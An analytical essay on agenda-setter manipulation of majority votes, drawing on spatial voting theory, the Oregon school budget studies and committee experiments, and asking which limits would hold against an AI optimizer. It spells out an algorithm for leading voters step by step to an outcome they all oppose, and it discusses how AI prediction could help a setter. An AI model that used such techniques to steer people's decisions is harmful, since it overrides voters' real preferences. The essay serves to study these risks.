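Suppose three voters have ideal points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The two numbers could be changes to a school budget and a road budget, so negative values mean cuts. The status quo is (3, 3), and the agenda setter wants (10, 10). All three voters prefer the status quo, so a direct vote would fail unanimously. Four votes are enough to get there anyway:

| Policy | Distance from voter 1 | Distance from voter 2 | Distance from voter 3 | Who votes for it |
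|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | Starting point |
| (3, −2) | 3.6 | 7.3 | 12.4 | Voters 1 and 2 |
| (11, 6) | 12.5 | 6.1 | 11.7 | Voters 2 and 3 |
| (−10, 6) | 11.7 | 20.9 | 10.8 | Voters 1 and 3 |
| (10, 10) | 14.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | Voters 2 and 3 |

With three voters, each side of the triangle formed by their ideal points is a median line. The setter finds each of the first three proposals by reflecting the current policy across one side and stopping a little short. Once the policy reaches (−10, 6), two of the voters prefer the target to it.

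A computer can do the same for any odd number of voters in a plane, provided they have no stable point. It needs their ideal points, the current policy and the target. It also needs a central point to measure distances from. A good choice is the center of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. The steps are:

1. If a majority prefers the target to the current policy, propose the target and stop.
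2. Otherwise, take many directions, say one for each degree of the compass. For each direction, calculate how far along it each voter's ideal point lies, and find the median. This locates the median line at right angles to that direction.
3. Reflect the current policy across each of these lines, then pull each reflection back slightly toward the current policy. Every point found this way would win a vote.
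4. Propose the one farthest from the center. It becomes the current policy. Go back to step 1.

Let *x* be the current policy, *u* a direction (a vector of length one), and *m* the median position of the ideal points along *u*. The candidate is *x* + 2(1 − ε)(*m* − *x*·*u*)*u*, where ε is a small positive number that keeps the candidate short of the full reflection. With 1,000 voters and 360 directions, each round takes 360,000 projections, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

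The procedure works because the setter can always move the policy outward. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) prove in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that if the yolk's radius *r* is greater than zero, some point both beats the current policy and lies farther from the center. Suppose a median line just touches the yolk, and the current policy is on the same side of the line as the center, at a distance *s* from the line. By Pythagoras' theorem, reflecting the policy across the line increases its squared distance from the center by 4*rs*. Three such lines form a triangle around the yolk, and for any current policy, at least one of them has *s* equal to *r* or more. So the setter can add almost 4*r*² to the squared distance at each step, and can repeat this until the policy is as far out as they like. Once it is far enough away, every voter is closer to the target than to the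 policy, so the target wins.

In the example, the policy's distance from the center goes from 0.1 to 4.9, then 8.6, then 13.3, which is past the target's distance of 10. But if the yolk is small, each vote moves the policy outward only a little, so the path can become very long.

When the list of options is fixed, the setter can influence the outcome by choosing the order of voting. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) shows that if the setter knows everyone's ranking and voters are sincere, a computer can find an order that elects a chosen option, or establish that there is none, in polynomial time. The computing time therefore does not grow exponentially with the number of options. The result holds for the amendment procedure, in which the winner of each vote faces the next option, and for the successive procedure, in which the group accepts or rejects one option at a time. Under the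 successive procedure, even a Condorcet winner is sure to win only if it comes last or second to last.

A system that only maximizes votes would abandon the path to (10, 10), because at (−10, 6) the setter's target wins two votes, while the original policy of (3, 3) would win all three. Likewise, when the coin division is (0, 5, 20), returning to (34, 33, 33) would give every voter more coins.

### What the setter needs, and what an optimizer could supply

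Feld and colleagues set out the assumptions behind McKelvey's picture of an all-powerful agenda setter. The setter knows every voter's preferences and can choose the order of voting, including when the status quo comes up. Voters notice tiny differences between policies and vote sincerely. There is no limit on the number of proposals or on how much each one may change.

A capable optimizer would help a setter most by predicting people's preferences. The Habermas machine already uses each participant's short written opinion to predict how they would rank a set of statements. A setter could use similar predictions to estimate which proposals would pass. These predictions would contain errors, as the virtual voters in the investment game did, but the setter can leave a margin for error by stopping farther short of each reflection, which makes the path longer. If a proposal fails, the current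 policy stays in place, and the setter can use the result to revise its estimates and try again.

The assumption about tiny differences is harder to meet. In the triangle example, the first proposal brings the policy only about 4% closer to voter 2's ideal point, and she might not think that worth a change. A theorem by Crès and Tvede implies that, in two dimensions, at least one policy is unbeatable if voters support a change only when it brings the policy more than about 13.4% closer to their ideal points. For any number of dimensions, a threshold of about 29.3% is enough. A status quo can still lose under these thresholds. With a 13.4% threshold, voter 2 would reject (3, −2), but she and voter 1 would both accept (3.5, 0).

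An optimizer can search for proposals that give each member of the majority a bigger gain, or it can explain a small gain more clearly. Neither would help if no proposal can satisfy enough voters. The coin examples hardly depend on this assumption, because anyone can tell the difference between nothing and 10 coins.

Whether voters vote sincerely depends mainly on the procedure. Feld and colleagues argue that if the setter reveals one proposal at a time, voters have little choice but to vote sincerely, because they do not know what will be proposed next. Voters who can predict the setter's next move may resist. However, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) proves that under some conditions a setter who proposes in real time gets her favorite policy even from voters who look ahead.

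The rules of the vote determine how much freedom the setter has over the order, number and size of proposals. If the status quo has to come up last, as it normally does in British and American parliamentary procedure, the winner must beat it directly, and (10, 10) cannot win. Skill at optimization makes it easier to write proposals and plan long paths, but it does not change such a rule, and people still have to vote at every step.

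A program can easily run thousands of votes among simulated voters, and they vote sincerely if their votes depend only on the two options in front of them. But they may not reliably choose an option that is only slightly better for them. In Koster and colleagues' formula, a virtual player who would gain a twentieth of one round's endowment under one referee votes for that referee only about 52% of the time. If a proposal needed the votes of two such players because a third was certain to vote against it, it would pass only about 27% of the time.

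## What limits an agenda setter, and do those limits hold against an optimizer?

McKelvey's theorem doesn't give the number of votes the setter's path takes. That number matters because an agenda setter might get a committee through four votes but probably not four thousand. Feld and colleagues found that the number depends mainly on *r*, the radius of the yolk (the smallest circle that touches every median line). This radius is larger when the voters are further from having an unbeatable policy.

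Their bounds assume an odd number of voters who each prefer whichever policy is closer to their ideal point. The bounds depend on where the ideal points are and how many votes take place, but not on the setter's skill, so an optimizer can't exceed them by searching harder. It can only get around them by changing the conditions, for example by holding more votes or adding new issues to the policy.

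### How far one vote can move a policy

Suppose the current policy *x* is at distance *d* from the center *c* of the yolk. In any direction, proposals can win only up to *x*′, the reflection of *x* across a median line.

To see how far *x*′ can be from the center *c*, we can reflect *c* across the same line to get *c*′. Reflection preserves distances, so *x*′ is as far from *c* as *x* is from *c*′. The line touches the yolk, so it passes within *r* of *c*, and *c*′ is at most 2*r* from *c*. By the triangle inequality, *x* is at most *d* + 2*r* from *c*′, so *x*′ is at most *d* + 2*r* from *c*.

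So one vote can take the policy to a distance of at most *d* + 2*r*, and *k* votes to at most *d* + 2*kr*. Moving from a distance of 5 to 25 takes at least 10 votes if *r* = 1, and at least 100 if *r* = 0.1.

The setter usually needs more votes than that. To gain the full 2*r*, the setter has to jump straight over the center, across a median line that touches the far edge of the yolk. Gaining 2*r* again on the way back would require a second median line parallel to the first, and with an odd number of voters no two median lines are parallel. Suppose three voters are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with *r* = 1. A setter who starts 5 units out, in the direction of one corner, and always proposes the farthest point that can win needs 12 votes to get past 25. The last two proposals each move the policy about 40 units, from one side of the voters to the other, which people might well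 notice.

Moving policy toward the center is much easier. The center beats, in a single vote, any policy more than 2*r* away from it, and two votes are enough to reach any point closer to the center than the status quo is. The bounds therefore protect voters from extreme outcomes but let the setter choose among moderate ones.

### Small steps and final votes

A group can make outward movement harder by limiting how much each proposal may change. Feld and colleagues calculated the effect for *r* = 1 and a maximum step of 6 units:

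| Current distance from center | Farthest distance after one vote | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4.58 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 6.08 | 1.08 |
| 7 | 7.81 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 10.58 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 15.39 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 30.20 | 0.20 |

The gains shrink because, far from the center, short winning moves outward run almost sideways. These values all fit one formula, in which each vote raises the squared distance by at most 12, twice the yolk's radius times the maximum step. Going from 5 to 25 raises the squared distance by 600, so it takes at least 50 votes under this rule instead of 10. With *r* = 0.1, it takes at least 500 instead of 100. Feld and colleagues suspected that in two dimensions a step limit would completely block outward movement beyond some distance, but did not try to prove it.

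A stricter rule puts the status quo last, so that the winner has to beat it directly. The winner then can't be farther out than *d* + 2*r*, however many proposals come before the final vote, so the setter may as well skip the other proposals and offer the best one that can pass.

### How large is the yolk?

These limits are reassuring only if the yolk is usually small. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1988), in *Centripetal forces in spatial voting*, proved that in two dimensions its radius is at most half that of any circle containing all the ideal points, and that fewer than a quarter of the ideal points lie inside it. They also proved that adding two voters on opposite sides of the center can't enlarge the yolk if the line between their ideal points crosses it.

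*On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* (Miller and Godfrey, 2008) collects computer estimates of the yolk's radius for voters placed at random in a square 10 units wide. The average radius was 0.66 with 25 voters, 0.44 with 75, and about 0.175 with 701 to 1,001. If the yolk is in the middle of the square, moving a policy from there to a corner takes at least 6 successive majority votes with 25 voters and at least 21 with the largest groups.

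But adding voters does not always shrink the yolk. Tovey (1990), in *The Almost Surely Shrinking Yolk*, considered voters drawn at random from a larger population. As more voters are drawn, the yolk shrinks to nothing if the population has a center such that any line missing it leaves more than half of the population on the center's side. A bell curve and an even spread over a square both meet this condition.

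When voters form three equal clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the yolk's radius stays at about half the distance from the center to a corner, however many voters there are. Adding voters to these clusters therefore hardly improves their protection against an agenda setter. Tovey warned against concluding that chaos is only a theoretical worry, because small committees make many real decisions and because data on the US Congress in the 1960s suggested a triangular pattern. A developer who trains a system on votes likewise can't assume that recruiting more voters makes the vote safer, because that depends on whether their opinions form a few separate camps.

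### Voters who see the agenda in advance

The path of 10 or 100 votes also assumes that people vote sincerely. If the setter must announce the whole agenda first, sophisticated voters can work backward from the last vote. An option is viable only if it beats every viable option that comes after it. The status quo comes first, so it loses only if some viable option beats it. The winner is then either that option or an earlier one that beats it.

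The winner is never more than two majority steps from the status quo, so it is at most *d* + 4*r* from the center, however long the agenda is. With *r* = 1, a setter who starts at a distance of 5 from the center can't get past 9.

Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast analyzed agendas of this kind in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981, published in 1984), using the idea of covering that Nicholas Miller introduced in 1980. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. A setter with an announced agenda can get exactly those options that the status quo does not cover.

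The uncovered set contains the options that nothing covers, so each of them can beat any other option directly or through one intermediate option. McKelvey proved in 1986 that the whole set lies within 4*r* of the yolk's center, and that several kinds of political competition lead to outcomes inside it. Miller and Godfrey report that the set's radius is typically about 2*r* to 2.5*r*. Banks showed in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (1985) that sophisticated voting may be able to reach only part of the set.

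The four-policy example from the first section shows how much protection this gives. Voter 1 ranks the policies A, B, C, D; voter 2 ranks them B, C, D, A; and voter 3 ranks them C, D, A, B. The status quo is C, and the setter likes D best, then A, then B. C beats D and also beats A, the only policy that D can beat. C therefore covers D, so no announced agenda can produce D.

The setter can still get A, although a majority prefers C to A. She announces that the group will vote on A first and then on B. If the voters reject A, B will beat C. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so they accept A, which then beats B.

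### A setter who proposes in real time

Ali et al. use the same example, with different letters, to show what happens when the setter doesn't have to announce anything. She makes one proposal per round, choosing each after seeing the previous result. The voters know how many rounds there are and can work out what she will do. With three rounds, she gets D, which every voter likes less than the status quo.

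In the last round, the setter will propose her favorite among the policies that can beat the one in force. If C is in force, she will propose B. If B is in force, she will propose A, and if A is in force, she will propose D. Working back one round, the voters can see that having C in force with two rounds left leads to A, while having B in force leads to D.

So when she proposes B in the first round, the voters are really choosing between D and A. Voters 2 and 3 prefer D to A, so they accept B. They accept A in the second round for the same reason, and D in the third.

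All three voters would be better off if they rejected every proposal and kept C. They can't keep that agreement, because in the last round voters 1 and 2 would both rather have B. Foresight doesn't help, since each voter already correctly predicts what the others will do.

The result depends on a condition that Ali et al. call manipulability, which requires that for every policy except the setter's favorite, there is some alternative that both she and a majority prefer. They prove that when this condition holds, a setter with enough rounds can get her favorite policy, or come as close to it as she likes, from any status quo. When it fails, she can't do this from some starting points.

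When people prefer policies closer to their ideal points, the condition holds for almost any arrangement of those points in three or more dimensions. From any policy, the setter loses almost nothing by making a small move at right angles to the direction of her goal. In three dimensions, these moves form a plane, and a majority nearly always favors one of them. The setter proposes that move, tilted slightly toward her goal.

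In one dimension the condition generally fails, because no majority will vote to move policy from the median toward the setter's ideal point. In two dimensions it fails whenever her ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points. But she can avoid this by adding another issue to the package, even if she is already satisfied with the status quo on that issue.

The setter's power also depends on the deadline. If the rounds could go on forever, the setter in the example would get only B, because the voters would know she could never commit to stopping at A. A setter facing voters who look ahead therefore has a reason to invent a deadline. Ali et al. leave open whether voters could resist by forming blocs, so she couldn't play them off against each other.

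### Does real-time proposing escape the yolk?

Ali et al. note that the setter gets her way even if the voters nearly agree with one another and her ideal point is far from theirs. That seems to contradict Feld et al., since voters who nearly agree have a tiny yolk.

The two results are compatible. Ali et al. prove their theorem by showing that the outcome of *k* rounds can be reached through a chain of at most *k* steps, each of which a majority prefers to the one before. Every step obeys the 2*r* limit, so a setter who proposes in real time can exceed the *d* + 4*r* cap on announced agendas, but not *d* + 2*kr*. Going from 5 to 25 takes at least 10 rounds if *r* = 1 and at least 100 if *r* = 0.1.

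The actual number is probably far larger. Each step in the chain must also be better for the setter than the last, which rules out swinging back and forth across the center. Suppose that *r* = 1, the setter's goal is 25 units from the center, and the policy is 5 units out on the straight line between them. A step of length *t*, in a direction whose angle to that line has cosine *q*, can win only if *t* is at most 2(1 − 5*q*). It reduces the squared distance to the goal by 40*qt* − *t*². The best case is *q* = 0.12 and *t* = 0.8, which brings the policy from 20 units away to 19.92. Later steps can do somewhat better by zigzagging, but this is a very slow way to become a dictator. (The calculation combines the results of the two papers and appears in neither.)

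An agenda setter can therefore need an impractical number of rounds when the voters have a clear center. The bounds don't apply when the group is dividing money, because people then don't judge proposals by distance. Ali et al. prove that three rounds are enough for such problems under any voting rule that requires at most two thirds of the votes. Adding side payments to another decision turns it into this kind of problem, so an optimizer that can attach a benefit for some voters to each proposal is much more dangerous than one that can only adjust the policy itself.

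The need for a long series of votes to reach an outcome is also a weak protection when the voters are simulated, unless people must approve the final result over the original status quo.

### Challengers who only want votes

The setter in all of these examples wants a particular outcome. Kramer (1977), in *A dynamical model of political equilibrium*, instead studied challengers who each want only to win as many votes as possible against the last winner. He proved that when voters prefer policies closer to their own ideal, the winning policies move toward the minmax set, which contains the policies whose worst possible defeat is by the fewest votes. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of this set.

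A geometric argument explains the movement. Let *m* be a policy in the minmax set, and suppose that no proposal can win more than 60 votes against it. The current policy, *x*, is outside the set, so some challenger *y* wins more than 60 votes against it, say 70. Those 70 voters all have ideal points on *y*'s side of the line halfway between *x* and *y*. If *m* were on *x*'s side or on the line, all 70 would prefer a policy slightly closer to *y*'s side than *m*, which contradicts the limit of 60. So *m* is on *y*'s side, which means that *y* is closer to *m* than *x* was.

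Until the policy enters the minmax set, each winner is therefore closer than the last to every policy in the set. With three voters, the minmax set is the triangle formed by their ideal points. Once the policy is inside the triangle, a challenger may be able to win two votes with a proposal outside it, but the next challenger will bring the policy back toward it. A vote maximizer's policies may never stop changing, but they stay in or near the set.

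Some training methods have a similar structure. In HCMD-zero, the self-play version of the investment-game referee, each version had to win votes against its predecessor. If voters judged the versions roughly by distance from their own preferences, Kramer's result suggests that successive versions would move toward the center of opinion. Kramer modeled political parties, so applying his result here is an inference. The movement wouldn't require large changes between versions, because when voters judge by distance, a shorter step in the same direction wins at least as many votes.

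The inference depends on what the training rewards. If the reward counts votes, a version that wins 70% scores higher than one that wins 51%, and the argument applies. If the reward counts only whether a version wins a majority, the two score the same. Successive versions could then move outward by up to 2*r* each time, though this reward gives the system no particular reason to move in that direction. A person choosing which winning versions to keep could steer them outward.

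### Grouping candidates without seeing the ballots

The yolk bounds apply only to votes between two options. Many elections start with more than two candidates, and an agenda setter who groups them can then reach in two rounds an outcome that would otherwise take a long series of two-way votes.

*Strategic Partitioning and Manipulability in Two-Round Elections* (De Santis, Di Crescenzo and Mustaro, 2026) studies an organizer who divides the candidates into two equal groups. Everyone votes for their favorite in each group, and the two winners meet in a final. The organizer doesn't see anyone's ballot but knows the general pattern of preferences. In this pattern, the candidates form a circle, and each voter ranks them clockwise from a random starting point.

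Suppose there are 30 candidates and the organizer wants candidate 1 to win. The organizer puts candidate 1 in the first group and the six candidates just before it, 25 to 30, in the second. Voters who start at any of 25 to 30, or at 1, then reach candidate 1 before anyone else in the first group, which covers 7 of the 30 starting points. Candidates 2 to 6 also go in the first group, and the remaining candidates alternate between the groups, so that nobody else in the first group is the favorite from more than two starting points.

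The same arrangement makes candidate 7 the likely winner of the second group. In the final, only voters who start between 2 and 7 prefer candidate 7, so candidate 1 can expect about 80% of the vote. Yet voters from 29 of the 30 starting points prefer candidate 30 to candidate 1. Candidate 30 is unlikely to reach the final because, in the second group, only voters who start at 30 rank it first.

With 51 voters drawn at random, De Santis and colleagues found a better than 91% chance that the organizer could make any of the 30 candidates win by changing only the grouping. A larger field helps the organizer because it splits the votes of the target's opponents. As the number of candidates grows, the best length for the block of candidates placed just before the target approaches one fifth of the field.

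De Santis and colleagues chose these circular preferences to make manipulation as easy as possible, and they stress that real voters don't have such preferences. Their figure is therefore an upper limit and doesn't measure how vulnerable an ordinary election is. It does show that an organizer may not need to know how any particular person will vote. A rough picture of the electorate can be enough, and a model trained on past votes could provide one.

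## How much have human agenda setters gained in practice?

A school superintendent who puts a budget to a yes-or-no vote can get a larger budget than most voters want, without a majority cycle or a long series of votes. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modeled this situation in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, only an official can propose a level of spending. If the voters reject the proposal, spending goes to a fallback level that the law sets in advance, such as zero or last year's budget. The fallback is the status quo of the earlier sections, though it may be far below current spending.

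Suppose voters disagree only about how much to spend, and each votes for whichever of the two levels is closer to their ideal. Let *m* be the median voter's ideal level and *q* a fallback below it. A proposal *x* above the fallback wins the vote of everyone whose ideal is above the midpoint, (*x* + *q*)/2. Those voters are a majority if the midpoint is below *m*, so the proposal passes if *x* is less than 2*m* − *q*. The setter can go almost as far above the median as the fallback is below it. With *m* = 50:

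| Fallback | Proposals pass up to just under | Most the setter can gain over the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 |
| 45 | 55 | 5 |

A bad fallback therefore gives the setter power. With a fallback of 20, a budget of 79 passes even though a majority would prefer 50, the Condorcet winner. Voters can't get 50 by rejecting 79, because nobody will propose it. If the setter's ideal is 60, she can get 60 with a fallback of 20 but only just under 55 with a fallback of 45.

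Romer and Rosenthal prove that if every voter likes one fallback less than another, the setter gets at least as much spending under the worse one. Their proof does not assume that voters judge by distance. Their example is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the voters will accept. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can pass a plan so expensive that every voter would prefer a cheaper one.

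Requiring voter approval for every dollar to prevent overspending can instead increase spending, because it lowers the fallback to zero. In the example, the setter could then get almost 100, whereas a setter who may spend 45 without approval can get no more than 55. For this reason, Romer and Rosenthal warned about bills in Congress that would have made federal programs justify their budgets from zero every five years. If a majority was unwilling to let a program close, its agency would be in a stronger position than before.

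### What a vote maximizer would propose

Unlike the superintendent, a system that only maximizes votes would offer a small improvement on the fallback. It would offer a larger one if bigger gains made people more likely to vote for it, as they did for the virtual players in the investment game. Suppose 100 voters have ideal outcomes spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the fallback is 20. A proposal of 79 wins about 50 votes, a proposal of 50 wins 65, and a proposal of 21 wins about 80, because almost everyone who wants more than 20 prefers it.

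This still counts as exploiting the vote, since 50 would beat 21 by almost two to one. When developers train a system against a fixed rival, the rival serves as the fallback. A high vote share against a weak rival is poor evidence that voters got what they wanted. If each winner becomes the next rival, as in self-play, the proposals rise from 21 toward 50.

### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon law let each school district raise a certain amount of tax, its base, without asking the voters. Voters had to approve anything above the base every year. In Romer and Rosenthal's simplified formula, the base depended on the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6% a year, so a base of $1,000 in 1916 would have grown to about $24,600 by 1971. Many districts had a base too low to run their schools on, and some had none.

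This made Oregon a good place to test the model. If districts spent what the median voter wanted, their spending should not depend on the fallback. If superintendents and school boards used the fallback as a threat, districts with a low fallback should spend more.

In the real elections, unlike in the model, officials didn't know exactly who would vote, and they could try again after a defeat. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended the model to cover both. They concluded that a setter who wants the largest expected budget should propose a large budget first and plan to ask for less after each defeat.

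Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on their budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated how proposed spending depended on the fallback, after accounting for family income, the cost of school taxes to a household and the number of students per family. They also estimated that schools could not stay open if the fallback was below about $211 per student. Districts just below this threshold proposed 14.3% more spending than districts just above it. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 25%.

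Among districts above $211, however, a fallback 10% higher went with proposals about 1.8% higher, whereas the simple model predicts lower ones. Uncertainty about turnout might explain this, since it makes the model's prediction ambiguous. But the evidence for agenda power in these data comes from the threat of school closure, and doesn't support the exact formula 2*m* − *q*. The threat was real, because some districts had closed their schools for months after voters rejected a budget.

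### What voters didn't know

Oregon's setters may have gained more from voters' ignorance of state aid than from the fallback. The state gave districts an average of $229 per student, and Ladha and colleagues estimated that people voted as if this money did not exist. A district could ask for local taxes large enough to pay for the schools voters wanted, then spend the state money as well. Each dollar of aid raised spending by about a dollar and did not lower local taxes, so the aid increased proposed spending by roughly 30%.

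Voters' ignorance of the aid also made the fallback look worse than it was. The average grant alone was above the $211 threshold, so if voters had counted the aid, the fallback would have exceeded the threshold in nearly every district. In the model, voters approved higher budgets partly to avoid closures that the state money would have prevented.

Not all of the 30% was a gain at the voters' expense, because informed voters would probably have wanted to spend some of the aid on schools. The researchers also inferred voters' ignorance from the pattern of spending, without asking them what they knew. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* found a different pattern in Oregon referendums from 1981 to 1986, when large districts used state aid to replace local property taxes almost dollar for dollar. If they had also done so in 1971, setters would have gained little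 from hidden aid. The two studies' findings about the threat are consistent, however, as the later one found that large districts used inadequate fallbacks and the implied risk of closure to get more spending than voters wanted.

### Asking again after a defeat

All 111 districts eventually passed a budget, 69 on the first vote, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth. The 42 that lost the first vote hardly lowered their requests, from an average of $985 per student to $973. Sixteen of them asked for the same amount again, and three asked for slightly more.

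Ladha and colleagues had expected officials to learn from a defeat. Asking for $50 too much per student cut the expected yes vote on the first try from 53.5% to 44.6%, so a bad loss suggested that officials had asked for too much. Yet officials seem to have made only about 22% of the correction that full learning would imply, and the standard error was as large as the estimate. Because only 42 districts voted more than once, it is unclear whether officials learned a little or nothing at all.

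Officials may have had a good reason to change the budget so little after voters rejected it. Turnout tended to rise on later votes, and in some districts the number of no votes fell even as more people voted, which suggests that some opponents changed sides as school closures came nearer. A voter who rejected the first budget hoping for a smaller one usually faced almost the same budget again, with less time before the schools ran out of money.

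### When the fallback changed

The 1971 comparison is open to doubt because districts that spent little in 1916 may have differed from those that spent a lot in ways that a statistical model doesn't capture. A later change in the law provided another test. From 1987 through 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed Oregon districts at least the previous year's spending in dollars, even if voters rejected the new budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited the setters' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

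The safety net is an example of the superintendent's paradox, since guaranteeing the schools more money weakened the officials who wanted to spend more. Other things may also have changed in the late 1980s, and two of the researchers were testing a theory they had proposed. But the evidence from before the reform is consistent with the evidence from after it, and the separate study of 1981 to 1986 is consistent with both on the use of low fallbacks. Oregon's setters had real power, but their estimated gain from the threat of closure was about a seventh of the budget, far short of the arbitrary outcomes in McKelvey's theorem.

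### The flying club and the order of questions

An agenda setter who can't make a take-it-or-leave-it offer may still be able to decide which questions a group answers first. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, encountered this problem in their flying club, which had to choose which aircraft to buy. Preliminary meetings had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and the club was to decide by majority vote in a single meeting. Members held strong and conflicting opinions. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

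With that many options, a club cannot vote on every pair. It has to divide them into groups and eliminate whole groups at a time. An invented club with nine members and three possible fleets shows how the choice of question can decide the result:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Small planes | Mixed fleet | Large planes |
| 3 | Large planes | Mixed fleet | Small planes |
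| 2 | Mixed fleet | Large planes | Small planes |

The mixed fleet is the Condorcet winner, beating small planes 5–4 and large planes 6–3. Suppose the chair first asks whether the club should buy only one kind of plane, and each member votes for the answer that leaves their favorite in the running. They vote yes, 7–2. Large planes then beat small ones 5–4, and the club ends up with large planes even though six of its nine members prefer the mixed fleet. If the chair instead starts by asking whether to buy any large planes, yes wins 5–4, and the mixed fleet then wins.

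Plott and Levine ran experiments because one real meeting could not show what the same people would have chosen under another agenda. They concluded that within a range of circumstances, controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough to control the decision, but they did not know how wide that range was.

Conversation was an obvious thing to test, because Plott and Levine had tightly restricted what committee members could say to each other, and several theories suggested that freer discussion would weaken the agenda's influence. In the invented club, for example, the four members who want small planes could defeat the chair's plan if they knew how the last vote would go. They prefer the mixed fleet to large planes, so they would vote against buying only one kind, and the mixed fleet would win 6–3.

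In *Communication and Agenda Influence*, Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) designed an experiment to encourage discussion, but the agenda was still the predominant factor in the result. Better-organized groups might be able to resist. Members of the invented club can block the plan only if they work out where each answer leads and agree on a response, and being free to talk isn't enough for that.

### Steering a group through subcommittees

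Plott and Merlob (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, tested a more elaborate form of control. Ten people had to choose one of fifteen options. An administrator who wanted a particular result could set up two subcommittees, deciding who sat on each, who chaired it, which options it considered and what it would choose if its members could not agree. All ten people then voted on the two subcommittees' choices. The administrator could not remove an option from the fifteen, pay anyone or dictate a choice, and he knew only partly what the members wanted.

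The administrator can use this to help his favorite. He can assign it to a subcommittee whose members prefer it to their other options, and send its most dangerous rivals to the other subcommittee, whose members will reject them in favor of something weaker. The whole group votes only on the two survivors, so its vote is a limited safeguard.

The group tended to choose the administrator's target, and the participants thought the process was fair. Plott and Merlob suggest that keeping members unaware of the administrator's purpose may be essential. They chose the targets and the group's preferences to test the theory, so their result is evidence that such control is possible but gives little indication of how often an ordinary organization could use it.

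### What happens when anyone can make a proposal

When nobody controls the agenda, majority rule produces much more orderly outcomes than the chaos theorems might suggest. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) asked groups of five people to choose a point on a blackboard. Each member earned more money the closer the chosen point was to their own ideal point. Anyone could propose a new point, and voting continued until a majority agreed to stop.

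When the ideal points were arranged so that one policy could beat every other, groups usually ended at or near that policy. The researchers then moved one ideal point a short distance so that no policy was stable, but groups still ended close to the previously stable policy.

This doesn't contradict McKelvey's theorem, because these committees had no agenda setter with a goal, and such a small shift leaves the yolk small. The experiment supports the view that instability does little harm by itself.

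Fiorina and Plott found that results differed considerably between high and low payments. They took this as a reason to doubt experiments in which people have little to gain. The same doubt applies to using votes from annotators who don't care about the outcome to predict how citizens would vote on a policy that affects them.

The outcome also depended on when voting stopped. Some earlier researchers had ended their experiments once an option had beaten five others. If Fiorina and Plott had used that rule and people had voted the same way, 17 of 40 committees in one of their series would have reached a different result. Someone who controls only when voting ends may therefore have considerable power.

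### A chair who decides when to stop

Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues (2018), in *Stopping rules for majority voting*, measured that power with 245 students in 49 groups of five. The groups chose a point on a plane, using arrangements of ideal points from Fiorina and Plott. Each round, a computer picked a random member to make a proposal, and the group voted between it and the current policy. Some groups stopped when a majority wanted to, some after 15 minutes, and some when a chair decided. The chair was always the member whose ideal point was farthest from the center.

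Chairs had one vote in five and couldn't choose the proposals, but they could refuse to stop until the group reached a policy they liked. The results were more favorable to them than under the other rules. In theory, if there is a stable central policy, the chair can hold out for a point between it and her own ideal, but moving any further would lose her the majority. If there is no stable policy, in theory she gets her ideal point.

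Groups with a chair could go on for more than three times as many rounds as groups without one. But the chairs who kept their groups voting longest did not get results closer to their ideal points than other chairs did.

Members of the 15-minute groups could have exploited the deadline. The starting policy was so far out that a majority would have preferred any member's ideal point to it. The first person with the right to propose could have waited until time had almost run out, then offered their own ideal point as a take-it-or-leave-it choice. Dougherty and colleagues thought people might not consider this, or might feel it broke a political norm. These groups' results differed little from those of groups that could vote to stop.

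### Setters who had to bargain

In the Romer–Rosenthal model, voters accept any proposal that is even slightly better than the status quo. Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, tested whether people do the same. They gave one participant the sole right to make proposals to a voting body. These setters could bargain with the voters, but they could not simply impose their favorite among the options that would beat the status quo.

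Voters who can only vote yes or no can still bargain if they are willing to reject an offer that would make them better off. Suppose the median voter's ideal is 50, the fallback is 20, and voters accept a budget only if it is at least 10 units closer to their ideal than the fallback is. The highest budget that passes then drops from just under 80 to 70, which is still 20 more than the median voter wants. If the fallback is 45, no increase can pass, because the fallback is already only 5 units from the median voter's ideal.

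A small committee can make such a refusal work because the setter can see that its members mean it. Thousands of people voting separately on a school budget find this harder, which may be why Oregon's officials could ask for nearly the same amount again. Other laboratory results suggest that the setter's exact powers also matter. *Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) compared ordinary majority rule with closed rules, which restrict who may make proposals. In both cases, groups tended to choose options that no coalition with the power to change the outcome would want to replace. A setter who can block every change has more such options to hold out for than one who can only suggest changes.

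Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, found in experiments with three-person committees that duplicating the bureau that made the proposals was not enough to curb the agenda setter's power. Either bureau could win votes by offering something nearer to the median, but two agencies that both want large budgets have little reason to undercut each other. The same could be true of two copies of an AI system with the same goal.

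### Which of these restraints would work against an AI proposer?

A better fallback limits any setter, however capable. If the fallback is 45 and the median voter's ideal is 50, even a setter who knows every voter's preferences can't get more than 55 in a single vote about the amount alone. The other limits depend on what voters know and how human setters behave.

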